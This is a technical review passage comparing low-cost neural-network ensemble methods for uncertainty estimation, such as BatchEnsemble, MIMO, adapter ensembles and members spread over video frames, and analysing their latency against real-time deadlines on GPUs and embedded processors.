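*LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) applied weight sharing to transformers, networks built around a mechanism called attention. Its ensemble of 16 had about a fourteenth as many weights as 16 full networks, used a ninth of the memory and ran over 5 times faster on single images. Training took about as long as for the full networks, and each member still needed its own pass through the network.

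### Several members inside one network

A multi-input multi-output (MIMO) network takes M inputs at once and has M output layers. During training, the inputs are different random examples, and each output layer learns to label its own input. In use, all M inputs are copies of the same image, so one evaluation gives M predictions. Only the input and output layers grow, which saves most of each of the four costs.

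The method needs a network with spare capacity because all the members share the middle layers. Thuy and Benoit cite earlier findings that three or four members usually work best. Feeding the same example to several inputs during part of the training makes the predictions more accurate but also more alike.

Packed-Ensembles also fit several small members into one network. According to Mühlematter and colleagues, they use grouped convolutions, which divide a layer's channels into groups with no connections between them. Dividing a 1,000 by 1,000 layer into four groups leaves four blocks of 250 by 250, or 250,000 weights in total. Doubling the layer's width restores the total to 1,000,000, in four blocks of 500 by 500. Packed-Ensembles save weights by making each member smaller, much as Lobacheva and colleagues did in experiments that divided a fixed number of weights among several networks.

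### Distilling the ensemble

Distilling an ensemble into one network, as Kim and colleagues did with language models, adds a training run but reduces storage, arithmetic and running time to those of a single network. However, the resulting network has no separate members whose disagreement could be used to estimate uncertainty.

Distillation can also speed up the training of an ensemble. Sakai and colleagues describe a variant in which the members start from different random weights and learn from the probabilities that one trained network outputs. The members learn faster because these probabilities carry more information than the labels alone.

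The table compares the costs of M predictions. Running time assumes a single processor.

| Method | Training | Storage | Arithmetic per input | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | M runs | M networks | M evaluations | Up to M times one network |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One run | One network | M evaluations | Up to M times one network |
| Snapshot ensemble | One run | M networks | M evaluations | Up to M times one network |
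| BatchEnsemble | Between one run and M | Slightly over one network | M evaluations | Lower if the processor has idle capacity |
| LoRA ensemble | About the same as fine-tuning M networks | Slightly over one network | M evaluations | Lower if the processor has idle capacity |
| MIMO | One slightly longer run | About one network | About one evaluation | About one network |
| Packed-Ensembles | One run | Depends on width | Depends on width | Depends on width |
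| Distillation | M runs plus one | One network | One evaluation | One network |

### BatchEnsemble on industrial parts

Thuy and Benoit make the strongest case for BatchEnsemble, which they compared with deep, snapshot and MIMO ensembles. They trained small networks of about 81,000 weights on 5,100 synthetic images of five industrial parts and used ten other parts as unfamiliar inputs. All the ensembles had eight members except MIMO, which worked best with three.

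| Method | Accuracy | NLL | Training time | Evaluation time | Stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 97.7% | 0.105 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble | 98.5% | 0.044 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 97.2% | 0.105 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| BatchEnsemble | 98.7% | 0.050 | 1.85 | About 1.5 | About 1.1 |
| MIMO | 96.6% | 0.106 | 1.5 | About 1.15 | About 1 |

The computing requirements are multiples of a single network's. BatchEnsemble matched the deep ensemble's accuracy and came close on NLL. Its members also disagreed about as much as the deep ensemble's did, rarely on familiar parts and much more often on unfamiliar ones. Snapshots and MIMO also gave higher uncertainty on unfamiliar parts, but most of it was aleatoric.

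Thuy and Benoit then simulated a sorting station that passes uncertain images to a person. They mixed familiar and unfamiliar parts, rejected every image whose total uncertainty exceeded a threshold, and measured accuracy on the rest. BatchEnsemble was more accurate than the deep ensemble at every threshold. MIMO was about as accurate as the deep ensemble even though its predictions disagreed only weakly, probably because this test used total uncertainty, which includes aleatoric uncertainty.

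### BatchEnsemble on photographs

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using four members or four dropout evaluations, and repeated everything with five random seeds. They measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here equals the epistemic term in the entropy formula.

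| Measure | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary images | 94.1% | 93.6% | 93.8% | 95.2% |
| Calibration error, ordinary images | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.032 | 0.007 |
| Calibration error, heavily distorted images | 0.323 | 0.251 | 0.308 | 0.206 |
| Disagreement, ordinary images | none | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.037 |
| Disagreement, heavily distorted images | none | 0.088 | 0.008 | 0.176 |
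| Disagreement, house numbers | none | 0.122 | 0.010 | 0.277 |
| AUROC, house numbers | 0.893 | 0.884 | 0.888 | 0.924 |

BatchEnsemble's accuracy was only 1.4 percentage points below the deep ensemble's, but the disagreement among its members was about one-eighteenth as large. It performed much like a single network in calibration and in detecting house numbers.

A second experiment used a simple network for handwritten digits. The BatchEnsemble members gave almost identical labels, even for pictures of clothing, and their weight vectors were nearly parallel. The deep ensemble's members differed from one another in both their labels and the directions of their weight vectors.

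Zamyatin and colleagues also show mathematically that BatchEnsemble can reach only a tiny part of the weight combinations open to a deep ensemble. Dividing one BatchEnsemble member's weight matrix by another's, entry by entry, always gives a matrix of rank one, which is rarely true of two separately trained networks. This restriction doesn't imply that the members have to agree. If the numbers in rᵢ and sᵢ are random signs, for example, about half the weights in a layer have opposite signs in any two members.

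### Can size and training length explain the conflict?

Wen and colleagues reported larger gains than Zamyatin and colleagues. In their tests on CIFAR-100, BatchEnsemble raised accuracy from 78.3% to 80.3%, while four separate networks reached 81.0%. Wen and colleagues used wider and deeper networks than Zamyatin and colleagues and trained them for 250 to 375 passes through the data instead of 75. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the difference in gains largely to scale and believe that much of the reported gain came from the extra capacity.

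Wen and colleagues measured BatchEnsemble's gain over a single network of the same width, so capacity alone cannot explain it. Longer training might explain part of it, since BatchEnsemble trained for 375 passes and the single network for 250. Wen and colleagues justify the extra passes by noting that each member received only a quarter of every batch.

Network size also does not explain the results on industrial parts. Thuy and Benoit's network was about 140 times smaller than ResNet-18, yet its BatchEnsemble members disagreed as much as separate networks did. Their easier task, far smaller number of training images, and use of eight members instead of four could each have mattered.

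The amount of training data is a plausible factor. Wen and colleagues measured how often ensemble members gave different labels, although Zamyatin and colleagues write that the earlier study did not analyse diversity. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, BatchEnsemble's rate of disagreement was between those of Monte Carlo dropout and separate networks. With half the data or less, it was about the same as that of separate networks. Wen and colleagues suggest that weights stay closer to their starting values when data are scarce, so different starting values have more effect.

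The members' starting values may also matter. Zamyatin and colleagues drew the numbers in rᵢ and sᵢ from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. Two members of a large layer then begin with a cosine similarity of about 0.64, where 1 means that their weight vectors point the same way. With random signs, the similarity would be close to zero. Wen and colleagues found that random signs gave enough diversity, and Thuy and Benoit repeat the claim that random signs often give more diversity than normally distributed numbers. Zamyatin and colleagues did not compare the two methods, so their result may partly reflect their choice of starting values.

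Another version rescales individual entries of each convolution filter instead of whole channels. This extra freedom raised disagreement on house numbers from 0.010 to 0.043, still far below the deep ensemble's 0.277. AUROC rose from 0.888 to 0.911, but accuracy on ordinary images fell to 93.1%.

They did not train longer, use larger networks or repeat the earlier study's exact settings, so the role of scale remains a conjecture. They also leave regression and transformers to future work, though there is already some discouraging evidence on transformers. Mühlematter and colleagues trained a 16-member BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-100 and got 68.8% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for a single network.

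The two studies also differ on how much training time BatchEnsemble saves, even though both used the same model of graphics processor. Zamyatin and colleagues showed every image to every member in each pass, and their BatchEnsemble took 61 minutes to train, compared with 75 for four separate networks and 15 for one. Thuy and Benoit's eight members took less than twice as long to train as a single network, probably because their network was so small that it left most of the processor idle. The saving is therefore probably smaller for networks large enough to keep the processor busy.

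### What shared training does to disagreement

A developer can also save computation by training one network for a while, then copying it and training the copies separately. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much this reduces disagreement among the networks, using small language models that read text one byte at a time. The copies saw the same remaining text in different orders, and all their weights could change. The networks in the comparison ensembles had different starting weights and data orders from the beginning.

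With b for the amount of training shared and T for the total, the lost share of disagreement was approximately

$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}.$$

The table applies this to an ensemble of five and counts training in complete runs of one network.

| Training shared | Training for five members | Disagreement kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 runs | 100% |
| 1% | 4.96 runs | 89% |
| 10% | 4.60 runs | 69% |
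| 25% | 4.00 runs | 54% |
| 50% | 3.00 runs | 37% |

Sharing the early part of training reduces the networks' disagreement much more than it reduces the training computation. If five networks share the first tenth of training, this saves 8% of the computation but loses 31% of the disagreement. Sharing the first half loses about 63%, and the same computation could train three independent networks instead. These would keep their full disagreement and take less time to run, although a spread calculated from three networks is noisier than one from five.

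The measured branch points lay between 0.5% and 62.5% of training. The formula cannot hold at the end of training, where it gives a loss of 86%. Copies made then are identical, so the loss must be 100%.

The law describes average disagreement over many pieces of text, so it doesn't show whether every input loses the same proportion of its disagreement. If all inputs did, their ranking would stay the same and a lower alarm threshold would compensate. But if shared training removed disagreement mainly on unfamiliar inputs, the alarm would miss the cases that matter most.

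When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained pairs of adapters from a checkpoint at 62.5% of training, the pairs disagreed a quarter to half as much as full copies from the same checkpoint. According to the formula, full copies would keep about 30% of the disagreement between independent networks, so adapters would keep roughly 8% to 15%. Raising the adapters' rank improved the individual models, but even at a rank of half the model's width, adapters disagreed less than half as much as full copies.

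### Why adapters looked better in another study

Mühlematter and colleagues found that adapter members were more diverse than fully trained ones, and often more accurate and better calibrated. On CIFAR-100, with a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, they obtained these results:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, all weights fine-tuned | 76.6% | 0.145 | 1.181 |
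| Sixteen such networks | 79.8% | 0.100 | 0.745 |
| One network with adapters | 79.6% | 0.014 | 0.671 |
| Sixteen adapter members | 82.5% | 0.035 | 0.587 |

One network with adapters was almost as accurate as an ensemble of 16 fully fine-tuned networks and much better calibrated. Ensembling added 2.9 percentage points of accuracy with adapters and 3.2 with full fine-tuning. Most of the adapters' advantage on this dataset therefore came from how each member was fine-tuned, not from disagreement between members. Mühlematter and colleagues suggest that training fewer weights may improve calibration.

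Their skin-lesion experiment gives better evidence of diversity. Ensembling raised accuracy by 4.8 points with adapters but only 1.7 with full fine-tuning, although single networks of the two kinds were about equally accurate. Members of the adapter ensemble also gave different labels more often. But full fine-tuning was slightly more accurate on movie-review sentences and environmental sounds.

The results conflict with those of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues partly because the baselines differ. All 16 fully fine-tuned networks started from the same pretrained weights and stayed close to them, so they were themselves a late-branching ensemble and had probably lost much of their diversity before fine-tuning began. The street-scene ensembles of Landgraf and colleagues, whose encoders also shared pretrained weights, may have lacked diversity too. Beating such a baseline doesn't show that adapters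 match the independently pretrained networks that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used as their baseline.

This difference cannot be the full explanation, because Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also compared adapters with full copies from the same checkpoint, and the full copies disagreed more. Those copies had more than a third of their training left, which gave them time to diverge. They also continued the same task, whereas Mühlematter and colleagues fine-tuned for a new one. Neither study tested which of these differences mattered.

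Independent pretraining is usually too expensive for a team that fine-tunes a public model, so the realistic alternative is full fine-tuning from shared weights. Compared with that, adapters may give more disagreement for less storage. But every member still inherits the pretrained model's errors, and disagreement between adapters may not reveal them.

### Measure the disagreement directly

The BatchEnsemble members differed little on CIFAR-10, which accuracy alone would not have revealed. Zamyatin and colleagues recommend reporting disagreement between members alongside accuracy, calibration and detection scores. A user can measure disagreement before deployment by training the weight-sharing substitute and two independent networks on the same data, then comparing how much the members of each set disagree.

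Two reference networks are enough for a first check, because averaging over thousands of inputs removes much of the noise. The comparison should use pairs of members or correct for the number of members, since small ensembles underestimate disagreement. It should also include familiar, distorted and unfamiliar inputs. If the substitute will start from pretrained weights, the reference networks should ideally be pretrained separately. If that is impossible, the test can show only whether the substitute's members disagree less than networks fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

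High disagreement is not enough by itself, because badly trained members also disagree. Thuy and Benoit propose a score that rewards agreement on familiar inputs and disagreement on unfamiliar ones. If d is the fraction of familiar inputs on which a member's label differs from the ensemble's, and u is the same fraction for unfamiliar inputs, the score is

$$\frac{2(1-d)u}{(1-d)+u}.$$

With d = 0.02 and u = 0.50, the score is 0.66. If u is 0.01, the score falls to 0.02, even though the members still agree on familiar inputs, as they should.

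Anyone using disagreement as an alarm should also calculate the AUROC with disagreement as the score. Zamyatin and colleagues used the highest class probability instead, so their AUROC doesn't show how well BatchEnsemble's small disagreement separates unfamiliar images from ordinary ones. BatchEnsemble's average disagreement was five times higher on house numbers than on ordinary images, compared with 7.5 times for the deep ensemble, though the BatchEnsemble figure varied considerably between seeds. If disagreement is small but still ranks unfamiliar inputs above ordinary ones, the alarm may need only a lower threshold, but no threshold will make it useful if disagreement hardly rises on unfamiliar inputs.

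## Running ensembles on real hardware within a deadline

Even a good uncertainty estimate doesn't help a controller if it arrives too late. How long M members take to run depends on how much of their work the hardware can do in parallel, which varies greatly between processors.

### A simple timing model

Suppose one network takes t milliseconds per input. If the members run one after another, the ensemble takes

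$$T_{\text{sequential}}=M\,t.$$

If they run together on one chip, some of the time is the same however many members there are, such as the time to start the computation and run any shared layers. The rest grows with each member:

$$T_{\text{together}}=a+bM.$$

Running M networks together takes a + bM, where a is a fixed time and b is the time each network adds, so a single network takes a + b. Extra networks add little time if a is much larger than b. If a is close to zero, running the networks together takes about as long as running them one after another. *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (2024) describes the same range with a parallelism coefficient, where 1 means the ensemble takes as long as one model and 0 means it takes M times as long.

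The straight line holds only while the chip has spare arithmetic units and memory. Once one member keeps all the arithmetic units busy, each additional member adds about as much time as it would take alone. If the weights no longer fit in memory, the program has to load them again for every input, or it cannot run at all. An engineer therefore has to measure a and b on the device that will run the ensemble, at the intended size.

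An ensemble running on separate processors finishes only when its slowest member does. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), a study of language models that check text for invented claims, calculates latency accordingly, adding the times of calls made one after another and using the slowest time for calls made in parallel.

### Object detection on a graphics card

In *GroupEnsemble*, Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026) measured how much time an object detector saves when its ensemble members share most of their weights. The detector's encoder extracts features from the image, and its decoder turns a list of learned vectors, called object queries, into boxes with class labels. An existing training method trains several groups of queries but uses only one afterwards. GroupEnsemble keeps five groups and passes them all through the same decoder at once, without letting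 the groups exchange information, to produce five sets of boxes for each image. Overlapping boxes of the same class form a cluster, and the spread within a cluster estimates how uncertain the object's position is.

They compared this with Monte Carlo dropout and with five decoders trained from different random starting weights. The table gives their results on Cityscapes, the street-scene dataset that Landgraf and colleagues also used. Mean average precision measures detection accuracy, and probabilistic detection quality also accounts for the stated uncertainty of each box and label. Higher is better for both of these, and lower is better for calibration error.

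| Method | Latency | Weights | Probabilistic detection quality | Calibration error | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10.7 ms | 43.2 million | 9.4 | 11.8 | 37.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 18.4 ms | 43.2 million | 18.9 | 10.9 | 38.5 |
| Deep ensemble | 53.4 ms | 89.3 million | 19.3 | 9.8 | 38.8 |
| GroupEnsemble | 18.4 ms | 43.5 million | 18.8 | 10.4 | 38.7 |
| GroupEnsemble with dropout | 18.4 ms | 43.5 million | 21.4 | 10.4 | 39.2 |

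GroupEnsemble came close to the deep ensemble in about a third of the time, and adding dropout gave it the highest detection quality. The single detector scored poorly on that measure mainly because it doesn't estimate the uncertainty of its box positions, and its ordinary accuracy was only one point lower.

The deep ensemble remained better calibrated, especially in fog. Its calibration error on street scenes with artificial fog was 12.1, against 14.4 for GroupEnsemble and 14.0 for GroupEnsemble with dropout. A monitor is most useful in unfamiliar conditions like these, so the faster method's small disadvantage on clear images may understate how much calibration a user would lose by choosing it.

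Yang and colleagues also varied the number of query groups, so their results can test the timing model. With one, three, five, seven and nine groups, the latency was 10.7, 15.4, 18.4, 22.5 and 26.6 ms. A straight line with a = 9.0 ms and b = 1.9 ms fits all five to within 0.8 ms. Each extra group therefore adds 1.9 ms, compared with 10.7 ms for another decoder run in sequence. Detection quality rose from 9.4 with one group to 17.5 with three, 18.8 with five and 19.7 with nine. Nine groups scored higher than the deep ensemble and took half as long.

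Part of this advantage arises because the researchers ran the deep ensemble's five decoders one after another to save memory, but processed the query groups and dropout samples in parallel. Running the dropout samples in sequence would have taken about three times as long. The deep ensemble might have been faster if its decoders had run together on a card with enough memory.

#### Why the weights only doubled

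The deep ensemble in the table has 89 million weights, whereas five complete detectors would have about 216 million, because its five members use the same frozen encoder and only the decoders and output layers are separate. The four extra decoders add 46 million weights, or 11.5 million each, so all the members share about 32 million.

Because its five decoders share one encoder, this network is not a deep ensemble in the usual sense. If the encoder misses a pedestrian in dark clothing, every decoder receives the same inadequate features, and all five may predict that nobody is there. Five separately trained detectors might give more varied predictions, but they would have to run five encoders instead of one.

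The latencies also cover only the decoder. The encoder adds the same time to every method in the table and so makes the relative differences smaller. If it took 20 ms, for example, the totals would be 30.7 ms for one detector, 38.4 ms for GroupEnsemble and 73.4 ms for the deep ensemble. The deep ensemble would then take 2.4 times as long as one detector, rather than five times as long.

### A camera at 30 frames per second

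A camera that records 30 frames per second delivers an image every 33.3 ms. Counting only the decoder, three sequential runs just fit at 32.0 ms, but four take 42.7 ms and five take 53.4 ms, which is too long. GroupEnsemble finishes in time with five groups, and even with nine.

The encoder and box clustering have to fit into the remaining time. Three sequential decoders leave 1.3 ms, which is unlikely to be enough, while GroupEnsemble leaves 14.9 ms with five groups and 6.8 ms with nine. These times were measured on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics card, and the computer in a vehicle may well be slower.

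A program that needs more than 33.3 ms per frame falls further behind with every frame. With five sequential decoders, the delay grows by 20 ms per frame and reaches 0.6 seconds after one second of video. Skipping frames prevents the backlog, but the program then processes only about 19 frames per second.

The deadline for a result can differ from the time between frames. If one processor starts on a new frame while another finishes the previous one, the two can process 30 frames per second even if each result takes 50 ms. This may be good enough for recording a map, but not for a controller that needs each result within 40 ms.

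### The slowest frame decides

Published latencies are usually averages, but a deadline applies to every frame. Suppose a program takes 25 ms on 99 frames out of 100 and 60 ms on the other. Its average is 25.4 ms, below the 33.3 ms deadline, but it misses the deadline about once every three seconds. Such delays can occur when another program uses the processor, when several programs compete for memory, or when a hot chip reduces its speed.

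Larger ensembles can make late results more common. If five members run on separate processors and each is independently late on 1% of frames, at least one is late on 4.9% of frames. With ten members, the figure is 9.6%. On a shared processor, a slowdown delays every member, and the delays add up. If each network takes a fifth longer, 7.2 ms instead of 6 ms, five run in sequence take 36 ms instead of 30 ms and miss the deadline.

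Yang and colleagues report one latency for each method but not the latency of the slowest frame. Their results show that GroupEnsemble is much faster than the sequential ensemble, but not that it would always finish on time. Checking this would require long recordings of its latency on the target computer while other programs are running, and each cycle would need some spare time for delays that did not occur during the test.

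A monitor can also use whatever outputs are ready at the deadline. If four of five members have finished, their average is nearly as good as the full ensemble's. The monitor should then apply the M/(M − 1) correction before comparing the variance with its alarm threshold.

### Small processors have little idle capacity

The A6000 could process extra query groups quickly because one group left much of it idle. Small processors often have less idle capacity. In *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, Klein (2025) timed ensembles of ten networks on two ARM processors for embedded devices, the Cortex-A72 and the newer Cortex-A76. One task used a small regression network, and the other used LeNet-5, a small image classifier, on handwritten digits.

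Klein compared the deep ensembles with a weight-sharing ensemble, in which ten output layers use one network's features. Its training includes a penalty that pushes the output layers to disagree on inputs unlike the training data. The table gives the times after automatic tuning of the compiled code, for batches of 1,000 inputs in the regression task and 128 images in the digit task.

| Task and processor | One network | Ten separate networks | Ten output layers on one network |
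|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, Cortex-A72 | 0.99 ms | 9.92 ms | 2.93 ms |
| Regression, Cortex-A76 | 0.46 ms | 4.58 ms | 1.22 ms |
| Digits, Cortex-A72 | 8.17 ms | 81.69 ms | 7.94 ms |
| Digits, Cortex-A76 | 2.55 ms | 25.49 ms | 2.96 ms |

The separate networks took ten times as long as one network in every case. The ratio is so exact that these times may have been calculated by multiplying the single network's latency by ten rather than measured separately. Either way, they are the times for running the members in sequence.

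The extra output layers take little time when they are small compared with the rest of the network. They added only 2.7% to the digit network's arithmetic but tripled the regression network's arithmetic. In the regression task, Klein found that deep ensembles needed about ten members before their predictions became stable, though this is only one simple task.

A controller usually receives one input at a time, so batch times can understate its latency. On the Cortex-A72, the shared digit network took 8.00 ms for a batch of 128 images, or 0.06 ms per image. A single image on its own took 0.51 ms, about eight times the per-image batch time.

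Software tuning can affect an ensemble's running time as much as the number of members does. Without tuning, one member of the digit ensemble took 26.5 ms per batch on the Cortex-A76, slightly longer than all ten took after tuning. An engineer whose ensemble is too slow should check how well the compiler uses the processor before removing members.

The same problem affects comparisons between methods. Klein reports that a Bayesian network using 30 random samples of its weights took 735 ms for ten images on the Cortex-A72. A method that calculates the mean and variance of each layer's outputs in one pass took 0.74 ms, about 990 times as fast. But the sampling ran in a general-purpose library, while the one-pass method used specially tuned code. Thirty passes through a tuned ordinary network of the same size would take about 5.6 ms, so a fairer estimate of the speedup is about 7.5 times.

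### One member per frame

Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze (2026), in *UfM*, found ensembles similarly slow on an NVIDIA Orin AGX, an embedded computer with a graphics processor. Their networks estimate the distance to every point in a single camera image. One network took 27 ms per image, and estimating uncertainty with an ensemble of ten added 252 ms, so the ensemble could process fewer than four images per second.

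Uncertainty estimation accounted for about 90% of the latency, energy and memory. That is the expected share if each of the nine extra networks uses as much as the first, so running them on a graphics processor brought no clear reduction. FastDepth, a smaller network, took 12 ms, but the ensemble still added 112 ms, again 90% of the total latency.

A robot's camera usually captures the same wall or chair in many successive frames. An ensemble can therefore run member 1 on the first frame, member 2 on the second and so on, then start again after the last member. Each frame needs only one evaluation, but the program must match predictions of the same object across frames.

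Sudhakar and colleagues' method, UfM\*, does this in five steps:

1. Run one network to estimate the distance at every pixel.
2. Group neighbouring pixels into regions and describe each region by a three-dimensional normal distribution, whose mean gives its position and whose covariance gives its size and shape.
3. Use the camera's known movement to project the regions from earlier frames into the current image, and match those that overlap there.
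4. Measure how far apart the matched regions are in three dimensions, then update a running average of this disagreement.
5. Look up the disagreement at each pixel and add it to the variance that the network predicts.

Matching the regions by their place in the image is important because the distance is what the predictions may disagree about. If one member puts a chair 2.0 m away and the next puts it 2.3 m away, both regions still cover the same part of the picture. With means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂, the disagreement between two matched regions is the squared Wasserstein distance

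$$W^2=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\big(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\right).$$

The first term measures the difference in position, and the second measures the difference in size and shape. If the chair's region has the same size and shape both times, W² is 0.3² = 0.09 m². The running average starts at zero and becomes 0.045 m² if both observations have equal weight, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.21 m.

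Sudhakar and colleagues tested the method on 100 indoor video sequences from a dataset not used for training. Each overhead figure in the table is the amount that uncertainty estimation adds to running one network.

| Method | NLL | Calibration error | Latency | Energy per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network's predicted variance | 4.10 | 0.24 | 2 ms | 10 mJ | 0.01 MB |
| Ten members on every frame | 1.33 | 0.17 | 252 ms | 1,857 mJ | 1,245 MB |
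| UfM\* with ten members in turn | 0.96 | 0.12 | 26 ms | 66 mJ | 1,245 MB |
| UfM\* with one network | 1.11 | 0.13 | 25 ms | 61 mJ | About 0.2 MB |

UfM\* gave better uncertainty estimates than the full ensemble while using less than 4% of the energy, although its distance estimates were slightly less accurate. It improved NLL mainly by raising the uncertainty where the ensemble was confidently wrong, but it sometimes set the uncertainty too high where the prediction was right. Combining UfM\* with all ten members on every frame gave the best NLL, 0.72, but saved almost no energy.

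UfM\* got most of its benefit from comparing predictions from different viewpoints, which lowered NLL from 4.10 to 1.11 with only one network. Alternating between ten networks lowered it further to 0.96, but that difference is smaller than the margin of error of about 0.19 on each figure. The ten networks also need 1,245 MB of extra memory because they all have to stay loaded. On a small robot, UfM\* with one network is probably better.

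UfM\* can keep up with a camera running at 30 frames per second, but its uncertainty estimates arrive later than the distances. The graphics processor takes about 29 ms per frame, and the main processor then takes 24 ms to compare the regions. If the graphics processor starts the next frame while the main processor finishes the last one, they can process more than 30 frames per second, but each uncertainty estimate is ready about 53 ms after its frame. The researchers also ran the version with one network on a miniature car with a Raspberry Pi 5 computer, where it processed 30 frames per second and used 63 mJ per image.

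### Traffic signs tracked over 11 frames

Classification makes it simpler to combine members over time, because the program can average their class probabilities. In 2023, Meding, Bodin and colleagues, in *You can have your ensemble and run it too*, applied this idea to traffic signs under the name Deep Ensembles Spread Over Time. For a sequence of T images, with σ(t) for the member that runs on image t, the prediction is

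$$p=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_{\sigma(t)}(x_t).$$

They trained five ResNet-18 networks on single images of signs and tested them on 11-frame sequences recorded at 15 frames per second. Each network ran on two or three frames of a sequence. All results in the table were computed after temperature scaling.

| Method | Evaluations per frame | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on rare signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
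| One network, one frame | 1 | 94.85% | 0.21% | 87.4% |
| One network, 11 frames | 1 | 97.34% | 2.88% | 87.7% |
| Five members in turn, 11 frames | 1 | 97.60% | 2.25% | 89.5% |
| Five members on each of 11 frames | 5 | 97.64% | 2.25% | 89.4% |

Running the members in turn matched the full ensemble almost exactly with a fifth of the computation. However, most of the improvement in overall accuracy came from averaging over 11 frames, which one network could do alone. Using different members added only 0.26 percentage points overall. It added 1.8 points on rare signs, but that estimate is noisier because it comes from only 625 sequences.

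Averaging over frames made calibration worse for every method. The researchers had fitted the temperature on single images, and averaging then lowered the confidence further. A temperature fitted on whole sequences might correct this.

Meding and colleagues also used the entropy of the averaged prediction to recognise types of sign missing from the training data. Both ensembles classified 91.9% of sequences correctly as familiar or unfamiliar, compared with 89.5% for one network. Temperature scaling raised the single network to 91.6% but hardly changed the ensembles, removing nearly all of their advantage. The researchers chose each entropy threshold using sequences that included unfamiliar signs, but the images a monitor processes in use may contain objects unlike any used to set its threshold.

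This test used total uncertainty rather than disagreement between members. Disagreement is harder to interpret when each member runs on a different frame. If the first member labels a distant, blurred sign incorrectly and the second labels it correctly from closer up, the difference could come from the members or the images. Running at least two members on some of the same frames would help distinguish these causes.

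### When spreading members over time fails

On the first frame, only one member has run. Meding and colleagues' method is then identical to a single network, and UfM\* adds no disagreement for a region observed only once. At 30 frames per second, the fifth member runs 133 ms after the first, by which time a car at 50 km/h has travelled 1.9 m. The tenth runs after 300 ms, when the car has travelled 4.2 m. This delay may be acceptable for a speed-limit sign visible from far away, but not for a child who runs out from behind a parked van.

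Averaging over past frames also delays the response to sudden changes. Suppose a monitor averages an uncertainty score over ten frames and raises an alarm when the average exceeds 0.5. If the score jumps from 0.1 to 1.0, the monitor doesn't raise the alarm until the fifth frame after the change. A shorter window responds faster but combines fewer members.

Fast motion leaves less overlap between frames. When Sudhakar and colleagues skipped frames to reduce the overlap, the advantage of UfM\* over the network's own predicted variance gradually shrank. The method also assumes that the scene is static and that the camera's position is known. If another car drives away, its distance changes between frames even when every prediction is right, and the method can count this movement as disagreement between predictions. Errors in the camera's estimated position can have the same effect. The method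 still worked with modest errors but became less reliable as they grew.

Predictions can agree across frames and still be wrong, just as predictions from different ensemble members can. On outdoor scenes very different from the indoor training data, almost all the distance estimates were wrong, in some cases by tens or hundreds of metres. The predictions varied much less than these errors, so both UfM\* and the full ensemble gave uncertainties that were too low.

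A controller with time for several evaluations per frame can combine the two approaches. For example, if it runs three members of a nine-network ensemble each frame, it completes a cycle in three frames. It can also measure disagreement among three members on the first frame, though a spread calculated from so few is noisy. Neither study tested this combination.

### Cascades save time only on average

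A cascade runs one member first and runs others only if its confidence is low. *Wisdom of Committees* (2020) describes a version that averages the predictions of the members run so far and stops once the confidence of that average is high enough. Easy images need only one or two members. On the hardest images every member runs, so the output is the same as the full ensemble's.

Raising the confidence threshold sends more inputs to the more compute-intensive model. *Learning to Cascade* (2021) treats the choice of threshold as a trade-off between accuracy and the number of calls to that model, which may run on a remote server. If it does, the worst-case time also includes sending the data and waiting for a reply.

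Take the five sequential decoders at 10.7 ms each, and suppose that the first is unsure on 20% of frames and the other four then run. The average latency is

$$10.7+0.2\times 42.7=19.2\text{ ms},$$

but every uncertain frame still takes 53.4 ms and misses the 33.3 ms deadline. Such frames also tend to come together. When a car enters fog, the first member may be unsure on every frame, so the cascade slows down just when a warning is most useful. A designer who must guarantee 33.3 ms therefore cannot use more members than without the cascade. The average computation still falls by 64%, which helps a battery-powered device.

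A cascade also misses cases in which the first member is confidently wrong. *Evaluation of Confidence-based Ensembling in Deep Learning Image Classification* (2023) describes a typical rule in which the program accepts the first prediction if its uncertainty score is below a threshold. If the first classifier at Thuy and Benoit's sorting station assigned high probability to a wrong label for a newly designed part, the program would accept that label without running the other members, and any disagreement would go undetected.

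One way to reduce this problem is to run two members on every input and call the others if the two disagree enough. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* tests a related method called arbitration, in which two models answer first and a third decides only if they differ. Every input then needs at least two evaluations, and two members agree by chance far more often than five do. Lowering the disagreement threshold would miss fewer cases but call the others more often.

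The thresholds need testing on data that wasn't used to choose them. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* chose the best of 36 threshold combinations on the same items it used for evaluation, and warns that the result is therefore optimistic. For a monitor, the test data should include inputs on which the first member is confidently wrong, because these errors limit how well a cascade can perform.

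### Random samples from an analog chip

A chip that produced several predictions at once would shorten the worst-case running time as well as the average. Klein describes a photonic prototype, which computes with light instead of electronic signals. To multiply an input by a weight, it passes light through a material that lets through more or less of it. It adds the results by overlapping the light beams.

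The light source fluctuates randomly, so repeated evaluations give different outputs. This resembles Monte Carlo dropout but needs no random number generator. Light of different wavelengths fluctuates separately, so the chip can produce several random samples at once. Klein's group also found a way to adjust the size of the fluctuations, within limits, by encoding the same total brightness as either a few strong pulses or many weak ones.

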